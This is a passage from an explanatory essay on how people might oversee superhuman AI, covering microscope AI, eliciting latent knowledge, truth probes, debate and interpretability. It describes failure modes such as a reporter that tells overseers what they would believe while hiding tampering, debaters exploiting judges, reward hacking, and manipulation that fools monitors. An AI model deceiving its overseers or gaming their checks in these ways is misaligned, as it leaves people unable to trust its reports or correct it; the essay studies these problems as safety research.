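Mathematicians have long said they want more than this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match, using a computer to work through far more cases than people could comfortably check. The proof was controversial. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, which the computation didn't help them do, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

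A proof that people can follow is also useful, because it often contains a method that solves other problems. This is presumably why Rubinstein set out the main steps of Alpöge's proof for human readers.

Carter's concern is strongest when people can't understand the claim they need to test. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientific revolutions replace a field's concepts and don't just add to its facts. Germ theory was one such change. A physician without the concept of microorganisms could still have tested whether washing hands saves lives, but would have had trouble stating a claim about which organism causes which disease. If an AI system's discovery involves a new concept of this kind, people can't design a trial to test it until they have learned the concept. Past revolutions took generations, but Carter thinks AI systems could shorten future ones to years or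 months.

He also expects AI to produce more output than any institution can read, which could bury useful discoveries. He proposes a "translation layer" between human and machine science, with archives for AI-generated findings and systems that explain results instead of producing them. He doesn't want research to slow down in the meantime, so the plan depends on these systems explaining results as fast as others produce them.

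### Using a model as a microscope

Most plans for advanced AI assume that people will let the system do something, such as propose a design, trade shares, or run a power plant. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, has suggested that people could instead study what a trained model has learned and act on that knowledge themselves. This idea is called microscope AI. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and in a longer comparison of safety proposals the following year.

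Engineers could use a neural network as a biologist uses a microscope, to learn about the world rather than about the instrument. For example, they might train a network to predict how materials behave under stress, then search its weights and activations for the regularities it has learned. They would check these in the laboratory and use them to design a particle accelerator themselves, instead of asking the network for a design.

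Under microscope AI, understanding is the purpose of building a system, so the objection that complete understanding defeats the purpose doesn't apply. People build the network because training finds regularities they would have missed, and they benefit only to the extent that they can understand those regularities. The oversight problem also becomes much smaller, since the network proposes no actions and nobody has to reward it for looking good to a judge.

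The disadvantage is that people have to understand what the system knows before they can use it. The AlphaZero study is probably the closest anyone has come to testing microscope AI with top human experts. The grandmasters learned something from the network's internals, but afterwards they still missed more than half of the puzzles, and none of them would have had a realistic chance of beating AlphaZero in a game.

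Carter recounts how two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a 2005 chess tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. After AlphaZero, he writes, a human partner added nothing. If the same happens in other fields, an organisation that learns from its models and then acts for itself will lose to one that lets its models act. Hubinger recognised this difficulty with microscope AI, which can compete only if people don't badly need systems that act on their own.

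### How much would a readable model be worth?

The most ambitious version of the microscope would be a model designed from the start for people to read. Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of what agents are, proposed one in *Research Agenda* (2025), the opening post of a series called *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. A world-model is a system's internal account of how the world works. Ruthenis wants to build one that has no goals, takes no actions, and is written in a symbolic language people can learn to read. He hopes it would contain enough knowledge to show how to make advanced AI safe or how to raise the intelligence of adult humans.

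Reading it would still be hard. He compares the task to understanding a vast program while learning new physics from a textbook. But he thinks this is far easier than current interpretability research, because researchers don't have a key for decoding their networks' internal representations.

Ruthenis begins his argument that such a model could exist with how people understand complex things. Nobody can hold more than a few things in mind at once, yet people understand economies and living bodies by splitting them into parts, such as a body's organs, tissues and cells, understanding each part separately, and then understanding the whole in terms of its parts. He says this works because the world itself is built in layers, so each step is simple for someone who has taken the previous ones.

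He then proposes to find this structure by compression. A program would search for the shortest description of a huge body of data, written in an ordinary programming language such as Python. If the best description needs concepts that Python lacks, it has to define them, and every definition adds to its length. Writing out a network with a billion weights at 16 bits each would take 16 billion bits. Ten thousand definitions of 1,000 bits each, all building on earlier ones, would take only 10 million. The search would therefore select the chain of definitions, and people could follow it from Python to the unfamiliar concepts.

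By these numbers, the chain is better only if it exists and does the same job as the network. Even then, a commenter pointed out, the shortest program is not always the most readable, and some Python programs are very hard to understand for reasons other than length. The shortest description of a forest, for example, could be closer to the laws of physics and a starting state than to anything about trees. Ruthenis agreed that part of his hope depends on the universe being understandable in the right way.

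Another reader cited a theorem by Shane Legg which implies that powerful predictors have to be complex. Ruthenis replied that complex things can still be usable. For example, nobody could memorize Wikipedia, but a reader can find the page they want and ignore the rest. This is a fair answer for someone who needs one fact, but it helps less if the danger in a plan comes from a combination of facts scattered over thousands of pages.

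One commenter argued that, in most areas, people plainly don't understand even their own world-models. They ride bicycles without being able to say how they balance, and they speak grammatically for years before a teacher explains grammar to them. If people could inspect how their own vision works, learning to paint would be much easier. Ruthenis agreed that self-knowledge is incomplete but replied that every concept a person consciously uses, from cats to grammar, is a part of their world-model that they have managed to read. All of science and technology consists of such parts, so if people understood a superhuman world-model as well as they understand their own, they would gain an enormous amount of new knowledge.

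The commenter accepted this last point but not the comparison with science. Science is a collective effort, so it can only accumulate ideas that people can explain to each other. Scientists often can't explain the steps that happen in their own heads, such as sensing which problem is worth a year's work. A readable world-model would contain the explainable part but lack much of the rest.

The commenter then estimated that a readable version of GPT-10's world-model, if people understood it about as well as they understand their own, might be roughly as useful as GPT-6. That would be an alignment tax of about four generations of OpenAI's models. The commenter called this a wild guess with huge uncertainty and gave no calculation, so the figure is best taken as one sceptic's view of how large the gap might be.

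If the guess is right, the tool would be as useful as GPT-6. That would still have been a step forward when Ruthenis published his proposal, because OpenAI's latest model was then GPT-5. Someone who wanted a treatment for a disease might be glad to have such a tool. But Ruthenis wants one powerful enough to get humanity out of danger from AI, and anyone else with a GPT-10 could run the model itself. The safer group would have to end the danger with its weaker tool before the others caused a disaster, or persuade them to wait.

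Another critic expected the disadvantage to grow each year for any method that needs more human work for bigger models, because computing power grows exponentially while the supply of researchers barely grows. Ruthenis answered that everything could be automated except the last step, in which people read the finished model. The critic doubted that there would be enough labour to automate the earlier steps, and thought the plan would become practical only once AI systems had fully automated AI research.

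## Is it enough to get honest answers to the questions humans can ask?

An overseer who wants to know whether a plan is safe needs little of what a superhuman system knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) therefore proposes that people should be able to ask a question in their own terms and get a true answer whenever the system knows it, which is a much smaller goal than reading its whole world-model.

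The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, published their report. The three explain the idea with a story about a diamond.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

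People can follow some of these sequences, such as shutting a door in front of a thief. Others are far too complicated to follow, and one of them may end with a thief swapping the diamond for a fake or putting a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video still shows a diamond, so people rate it highly.

Yet the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, or it would have predicted footage of an empty pedestal. The owner can try to get this information by asking, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", the owner rejects the plan. They don't have to know how the thief beat the camera, even if the trick relies on physics no human has discovered. Informed oversight, by contrast, would require the owner to know everything the system knows about the plan.

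The owner could install more cameras instead. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this, partly because a capable enough system may find a way round any number of cameras. They also think it would be dangerous for people to keep adding sensors just to protect the diamond from their own security system.

A sceptical forum post, *ELK shaving*, asks how trusting this answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive people at all. If people just ask the system the question and believe the reply, there is no difference. That is why Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on how to train what they call the reporter, the part of the system that answers.

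### Why plain answers might be enough

Narrow elicitation means getting honest answers only to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. If a system builds a strawberry atom by atom, it doesn't have to settle whether the result is "really" a strawberry. But suppose someone swaps a woman's chair for an identical one while she is out of the room, and she asks why the chair looks the same as before. Even if the system doesn't think in terms of chairs, it would be plainly wrong to tell her that nothing has happened to her chair.

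With honest answers to the questions humans can ask, an overseer can tell whether the ordinary explanation for what people see is true, or whether they are seeing something else that looks the same. If a camera shows happy people, they may really be happy, or they may be actors, lifelike machines or a moving picture. The overseer needs to find out only that the ordinary explanation is false, not how the trick works, which might involve technology that nobody has heard of.

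In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues argue that there is a good chance honest answers to these questions are enough to use even very powerful AI safely. People only need the system to keep them alive and well, and to leave them free to work out for themselves what the distant future should look like. Whether they are alive and well is a narrow question, and in a world that is going well the answer is rarely borderline.

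The appendix also sketches how such answers could guide a system's long-term plans. A person uses them to compare possible versions of herself 24 hours from now, and might prefer the one who has eaten to the one who missed a meal. The version she prefers then does the same for the next day, and so on. The system predicts what the last person in the chain would approve of and acts on that. Nobody in the chain has to judge a world they don't understand, because each person looks only one day ahead.

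Ten thousand such choices cover about 27 years. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing an error that nobody later corrected, the chance of at least one such error would be about 63%. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could send the process off course, but point out that people already run this risk whenever they decide how to live and what to learn. They also assume that keeping people safe is fairly easy while the system competes with others for resources.

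### Two reporters that pass every test

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use situations that people fully understand. A weak AI system could run the vault, so that any attempt at tampering is clumsy enough for everyone to notice. People label each situation, and training rewards the reporter for matching their labels. They then hope the reporter will stay honest in situations they can't judge.

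Training could produce a direct translator, a reporter that puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
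| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | No | Yes |

The training set can contain only situations like those in the first two rows, where both reporters give identical answers and get full marks, so people can't tell from the results which one they have trained. If they label a few cases wrongly, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it copies their mistakes.

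People could make the training set harder. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator finds numbers 7, 9 and 42, and attacks through number 9. A second person watches the video, thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, and so sees nothing wrong. If the operator writes the label, a reporter that imitates the second person will get this case wrong.

However, a reporter that imitates someone thorough enough to check all 100 weaknesses will get it right. It still won't notice an attack through a weakness that only the AI system knows about. People could use AI assistants to learn more science and cover more weaknesses, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect this to keep up with what the AI system knows. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold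 that way.

### From coordinates to "inside the vault"

A direct translator can be very simple if the predictor describes the world in a convenient way. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what is at every position (x, y, z), measured in metres from one corner of the vault, and that the vault is 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. Its owner thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator answers "inside the vault" if it finds a position where

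0 ≤ x ≤ 10, 0 ≤ y ≤ 10, 0 ≤ z ≤ 4, and the record is "diamond".

If the record for the pedestal at (5, 5, 1) is "glass" and the record for (14, 3, 1) is "diamond", the diamond has left the vault. A programmer could write this translator in a few lines, and it doesn't use the video.

A translator can look up the diamond directly only if the predictor has an entry called "diamond". When the predictor describes the world in concepts that don't line up with human ones, there is an ontology mismatch. A predictor that keeps track of atoms has no "diamond" entry, so the translator would have to recognise a diamond from the arrangement of carbon atoms. If the predictor uses quantum fields, the translator also has to work out what counts as an atom. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which the predictor's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and people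 might not recognise them as concepts at all.

The mismatch also prevents us from getting the right reporter by making training prefer simple ones. With the coordinates, this would work well, because the translator needs only a few lines while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions from videos. But the translator grows with the mismatch, and the human simulator doesn't, because its size depends only on people. Once the translator is larger, a preference for simplicity selects the human simulator.

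The Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One prize went to Sam Marks, who proposed making the reporter continuous, so that its answers can't change much when the world changes only a little. For example, in a series of thefts, the thief might put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, twice as fast each time. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", so a penalty for sudden changes should count against the simulator.

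The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor but may completely change the world the sentences describe. A direct translator must then change its answers abruptly, so the penalty counts against it even though it reports honestly. A counterexample in this contest only had to be possible, so this one doesn't show that real networks work this way. ARC wanted a method that would work for any future system, and every proposal it discussed had some counterexample.

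### What perfect feedback can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They describe training with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and special nodes stand for the system's decisions and rewards. This lets them define two properties that people often confuse. An answer is truthful if it is correct. An answer y to a question about some quantity Y is honest if

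P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

for every other possible answer y′, where P is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. So if a system thinks there is a 70% chance that the sun was shining yesterday, "sunny" is the honest answer even if the day turns out to have been cloudy.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests rewarding correct answers to get honest ones, but two further theorems show how that can fail. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty and always misses one kind of bug, which occurs in ten of them. A system that predicts the engineer's labels can score 1,000, while an honest one that recognises every bug scores 990. Whenever a system can learn the evaluator's mistakes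 in this way, it must simulate the evaluator to do as well as possible in training.

Now suppose the engineer labels all 1,000 correctly but would be fooled by subtler bugs elsewhere. Both systems score 1,000, and training may produce either. The theorem applies to any training method that doesn't favour one perfect scorer over another.

This result is weaker than the title suggests, because it rules out only a guarantee of success. Ordinary training favours some solutions over others, though nobody knows which of these two it would favour in a very capable system. Researchers may also be able to influence which one the system learns by looking inside it. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even without an ontology mismatch, when translating is as easy as it was with the coordinates.

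*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then telling it in use that its evaluator is ideal. The hope is that the model will extrapolate, but none of the training evaluators is ideal, so it could just as well answer as the best of them would have. ARC suspected from the start that better data wouldn't be enough and that a solution would have to "open up the black box".

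### Reading the answer from the activations

Researchers have used linear probes to try to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true. A probe computes the same kind of weighted sum as in the AlphaZero study and classifies the statement as true if the sum is high enough. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, that correctly classified 94% of a set of clearly true and false statements. The information was already present about halfway through the model's layers.

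People had to know which statements were true to train the probe, and what it learns may not carry over to other statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights. For both models, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were 97% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. A classifier given only the wording was 49% accurate. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements were just 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements for the smaller model and 55% accurate for the larger one.

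An accuracy of 7% is much worse than guessing. A probe that had learned to detect whether the first number is bigger would be right about every "larger than" statement and wrong about every "smaller than" one. The smaller model's probe had presumably learned something close to this. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that adding a negation can be enough to make truth probes fail.

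An overseer most needs a probe for questions that nobody can answer, for which there are no labels. Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that uses only logic. It takes a question and looks at the model's activations when the answer "yes" follows it and when "no" follows it. If the probe gives these two versions the probabilities p and q of being true, training minimises

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

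The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident. A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. But suppose the text also includes a character who thinks the answer is "yes". A probe that detects agreement with this character can also give 0.95 and 0.05, so it can have the same loss as a probe that detects truth.

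In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this method and several others on data with such distractions. Most methods found whatever feature stood out most in the model. When statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning, the methods tended to pick up political leaning even if the prompt asked about accuracy. They also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as would happen when someone is looking for rare malicious code. No technique was reliable on any of the challenges, and combining techniques helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues include human beliefs among the features that may stand out more than truth, and a probe that detected those beliefs would be a human simulator.

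*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent with one another, as judged by the model. Models are far better than people at guessing a blogger's gender, and the method drew out more of this ability than weak human labels did. The researchers then tested it on pairs of poems, asking only which was better and counting the poem that mentioned the sun as the right answer. It did no better than chance. No method could have guessed that preference, but the example shows that a question has to match something the model already represents.

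Probes can still reveal things that a model hasn't written down. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On easy factual questions, a probe could read the final answer from the activations long before a monitor could tell it from the text. On hard science questions, the written reasoning seemed more genuine. In general, models' written reasoning has become a less dependable guide to how they reach their answers.

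More complex probes sometimes detect more information. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. When one model reasoned at length, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a small neural network scored 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But as with the observer model that named open paths, it is harder to rule out that a more powerful probe worked out the answer itself rather than reading it from the model.

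The design in *Activation Oracles* (2025) is probably the closest so far to ARC's reporter. It trains one language model to answer plain-language questions about another's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that such oracles can recover information that the other model learned in training but that isn't in the text. They can also develop blind spots for particular concepts, so an overseer who gets the answer "no" can't be sure that the oracle could have detected the problem.

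### How much of a model's knowledge can be put into words?

An honest reporter can pass on only what it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated which parts of the activations of Anthropic's Claude models are in a form the model is ready to talk about. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations in this layer)

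over 1,000 texts. J shows how a small change in one layer usually affects what the model says, at that point or later. From this they found a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. The verbalizable part of an activation is the best approximation that a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, can give.

In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

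The verbalizable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped in a different item from the same category. Swapping the word directions put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split the model's full representation of each item into its verbalizable part and the rest. Swapping the verbalizable part worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest worked in only 5%, even though the rest contained about 93% of the variance.

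People may be able to ask about more than a tenth of what a model knows, because some knowledge becomes verbalizable only when someone asks. The tenth is a share of variance, which measures the strength of a signal, not the number of facts in it. In another experiment, Claude continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines in roughly the right place. It was evidently using the length, but no numbers appeared in the verbalizable part until the researchers asked how long the lines were. The model then answered "46".

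A plain question was enough to bring the fact out, which is encouraging for narrow elicitation. But Gurnee and colleagues then changed every number in the forties in the verbalizable part to one in the sixties. The model now reported a length of 65, but it still broke lines in the same places when it continued the passage. What a model reports can therefore differ from what it acts on, at least when someone interferes with its activations. If that happened in the SmartVault, the reporter's answer could be that the diamond was safe while the predictor relied on its being gone.

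The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Everyone has a word for the length of a line, so these experiments reveal little about whether a model could answer questions about something people have no word for.

### Which dangers would narrow answers miss?

Honest answers to narrow questions can reveal many dangers that nobody understands. Suppose an AI system knows of a fatal flaw in its design for a particle accelerator. The overseer can ask whether anyone living nearby will be dead a week after the machine starts up. An honest "yes" is enough reason to cancel the project, even if the flaw involves a concept that no human could learn.

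Honest answers work less well for harm that leaves people looking healthy and content. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them, without ever having noticed anything wrong. A virus that slowly changed people's values would be just as hard to catch. Narrow elicitation can't distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand from random events in their surroundings. It also wouldn't report tiny machines in people's brains that hadn't done anything yet.

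As a remedy, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible futures. Suppose the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and had no reason to prefer one over another. If 999 of the resulting versions of the viewer think a world full of paperclips is bad and one is delighted with it, the system should go by the 999. Nobody has to know how the manipulation works, but the system has to be able to say what would have happened if other people, including hostile ones, had acted differently, and they aren't sure that it could.

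Going by the majority can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people slowly lose their minds in any atmosphere slightly different from the one they are used to. If the system considers 1,000 atmospheres and only one keeps people sane, the majority view comes from people who have lost their minds. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have the system favour conditions close to those humans have always lived in. The system would need to recognise which changes might matter, and people couldn't check this by asking whether everyone was well, because the honest answer would be "yes" for a long time.

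## Can other machines do the understanding for us?

Other AI systems can help a person oversee an advanced AI system by looking for flaws in its plans, studying its activations or working out why it behaves as it does. Together, the person and these helper systems might know what the advanced system knows, even if the person understands only a small part of it. How much the person still has to understand depends on what the helper systems do.

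### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right.

Chess shows why this might work. Suppose a beginner wants to know whether White can force a win from a certain position, and two superhuman programs disagree. The beginner can have them play on from that position, with the program that answered "yes" taking White. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the right answer is "yes". The beginner only has to know the rules to judge the result.

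*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a general version of this result, in which a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every question a computer could answer with similarly limited memory, however long it took. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE includes many questions the judge could not answer alone.

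The beginner still won't know why White wins, and the guarantee disappears if the programs make mistakes. If one blunders and loses a winning position, the beginner will reach the wrong verdict without noticing. When the debate is in words, a dishonest debater may also present a case so tangled that its opponent can't find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have designed a form of debate to reduce this risk, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

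In amplification, a person who asks AI assistants about a bridge's steel, traffic and wind can leave the details to them but has to understand how the answers fit together. Otherwise nobody may notice a danger that comes from the combination, such as a wind that makes this particular deck vibrate.

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples and a stronger student model learns from the labels. Suppose the supervisor sorts 1,000 programs into safe and unsafe and gets 800 right. If its mistakes follow no pattern, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels may be the true one, and the student can then do better than the supervisor. But if the supervisor always overlooks the same kind of bug, the student can learn to overlook it too, like the human simulator in the SmartVault. According to Elasky and colleagues, Burns and colleagues showed in 2024 that weak supervision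 can bring out strong capabilities, but the supervisor still needs some way to tell which of the student's disagreements are improvements.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people, who judged scientific and technological questions outside their expertise. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

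The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one answer that might be wrong, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Hearing both sides evidently helped people correct false beliefs.

The final score is still low for a choice between two answers. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If 92 people chose by tossing coins, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant in their test.

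Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Judges that start at 85% already answer most questions correctly, so a debate can fix few answers and could spoil many. Using panels of judges didn't significantly help. When several copies of one model deliberated, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true for panels of different models.

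Carro and colleagues chose debaters that rank above the AI judges on standard benchmarks, which measure the gap between them only roughly. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap by how many problems each model could solve alone. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The last column shows how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was with the critic than with the proposer alone. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

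| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

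Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but the critic made it a much better judge of a model that could solve five in eight. A critic can point to one input that makes a program fail, or one example that a proposed rule gets wrong. The judge can check that case without being able to solve the problem.

The gap in ability doesn't explain where debate worked. The first two pairs in the table have almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 percentage points, but only one benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as testimony to summarise. The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairs, this is only a promising hypothesis.

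Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange of rebuttals. But code and logic puzzles suit this method unusually well because the judge can test a critic's objections, which isn't possible when the objection is that a policy will do harm in 40 years.

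Debate may also work less well once training rewards the debaters for winning, though the evidence is mixed. Carro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

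### Machines that teach people about themselves

The judge of a debate can reach the right verdict while learning very little. Other proposals, such as activation oracles, use AI systems to improve people's understanding. A model could also explain itself.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should act as a teacher. Over a long conversation, it would work out what the user knows and where they are confused, and use this to help them understand how the model thinks. It would also offer explanations the user hadn't thought to ask for.

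The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then use puzzles chosen for that player to introduce an unfamiliar concept called "super_chess_37". The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only examples to learn from, whereas a tutor could have answered their questions. However, the paper reports no experiment comparing a tutor with examples alone.

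Kim and colleagues describe work by Hewitt and others that adds new words to a model's vocabulary. For instance, "machine good" could stand for the model's own idea of a good answer, which may differ slightly from a human's. These words might let us discuss concepts that human language has no name for.

A word alone doesn't convey the concept. Someone could ask for an answer that is "machine good" and receive one without knowing what they had asked for. They would have to learn the meaning from examples and corrections, as children learn what "fair" means. This could work for concepts that people can learn but haven't yet met. For truly alien concepts, people could only use the word to keep track of them.

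Teaching also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that methods which look inside the network may be better for high-stakes safety work. They suggest combining the two by switching off part of a network and asking the model to explain what changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with every change.

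Such tests can reveal a mismatch even when nobody suspects a lie. For instance, when Gurnee and colleagues altered Claude's activations, the line length Claude reported no longer matched the lines it wrote. So researchers who find a mismatch know they can't rely on the model's explanation, but they need other evidence to learn what caused the mismatch.

AI systems can also take over much of the research. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes an automated search for statistical models that AI agents can interpret easily. Language models tested the candidates, and those they found easier to interpret tended to be more useful to agents in later tasks. Automation makes it easy to run thousands of such tests, but they improve the understanding of the machine that takes them, and the paper leaves open whether people would find the same statistical models easy to interpret.

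### Explanations that no human reads

An explanation meant for a machine doesn't have to be short or put into words. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its research on this idea. In its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to predict how the network behaves.

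A computer could use a proof in this way, but ARC doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. A proof about a network has to account for every way its parts might interact, including coincidences that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. It is often very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. There is still good informal reason to expect it, because nobody knows of anything about π that favours one digit over another.

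ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning precise. A heuristic explanation starts by assuming that things are unrelated, then accounts for any connections someone has pointed out. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone points out another connection.

Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a way to compare explanations:

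total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation.

Both parts are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Each feature mentioned in an explanation adds one bit to its total if that feature could just as easily have been the other way.

The post's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each of which is true or false. The inputs pass through AND, OR and NOT gates, and the circuit always outputs TRUE. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so without an explanation this is as surprising as calling 256 coin tosses correctly. Better explanations reduce the total:

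| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations it can receive, so each TRUE carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise, and 256 of them carry about 106 bits. The last explanation removes all the surprise, because "A or not A" is always true. Stating it takes 1 bit for the final gate, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates.

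This method also shows when to stop looking for a better explanation. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, there may be no explanation with a lower total than the list itself, in which case the list is good enough.

### How an unreadable explanation could raise an alarm

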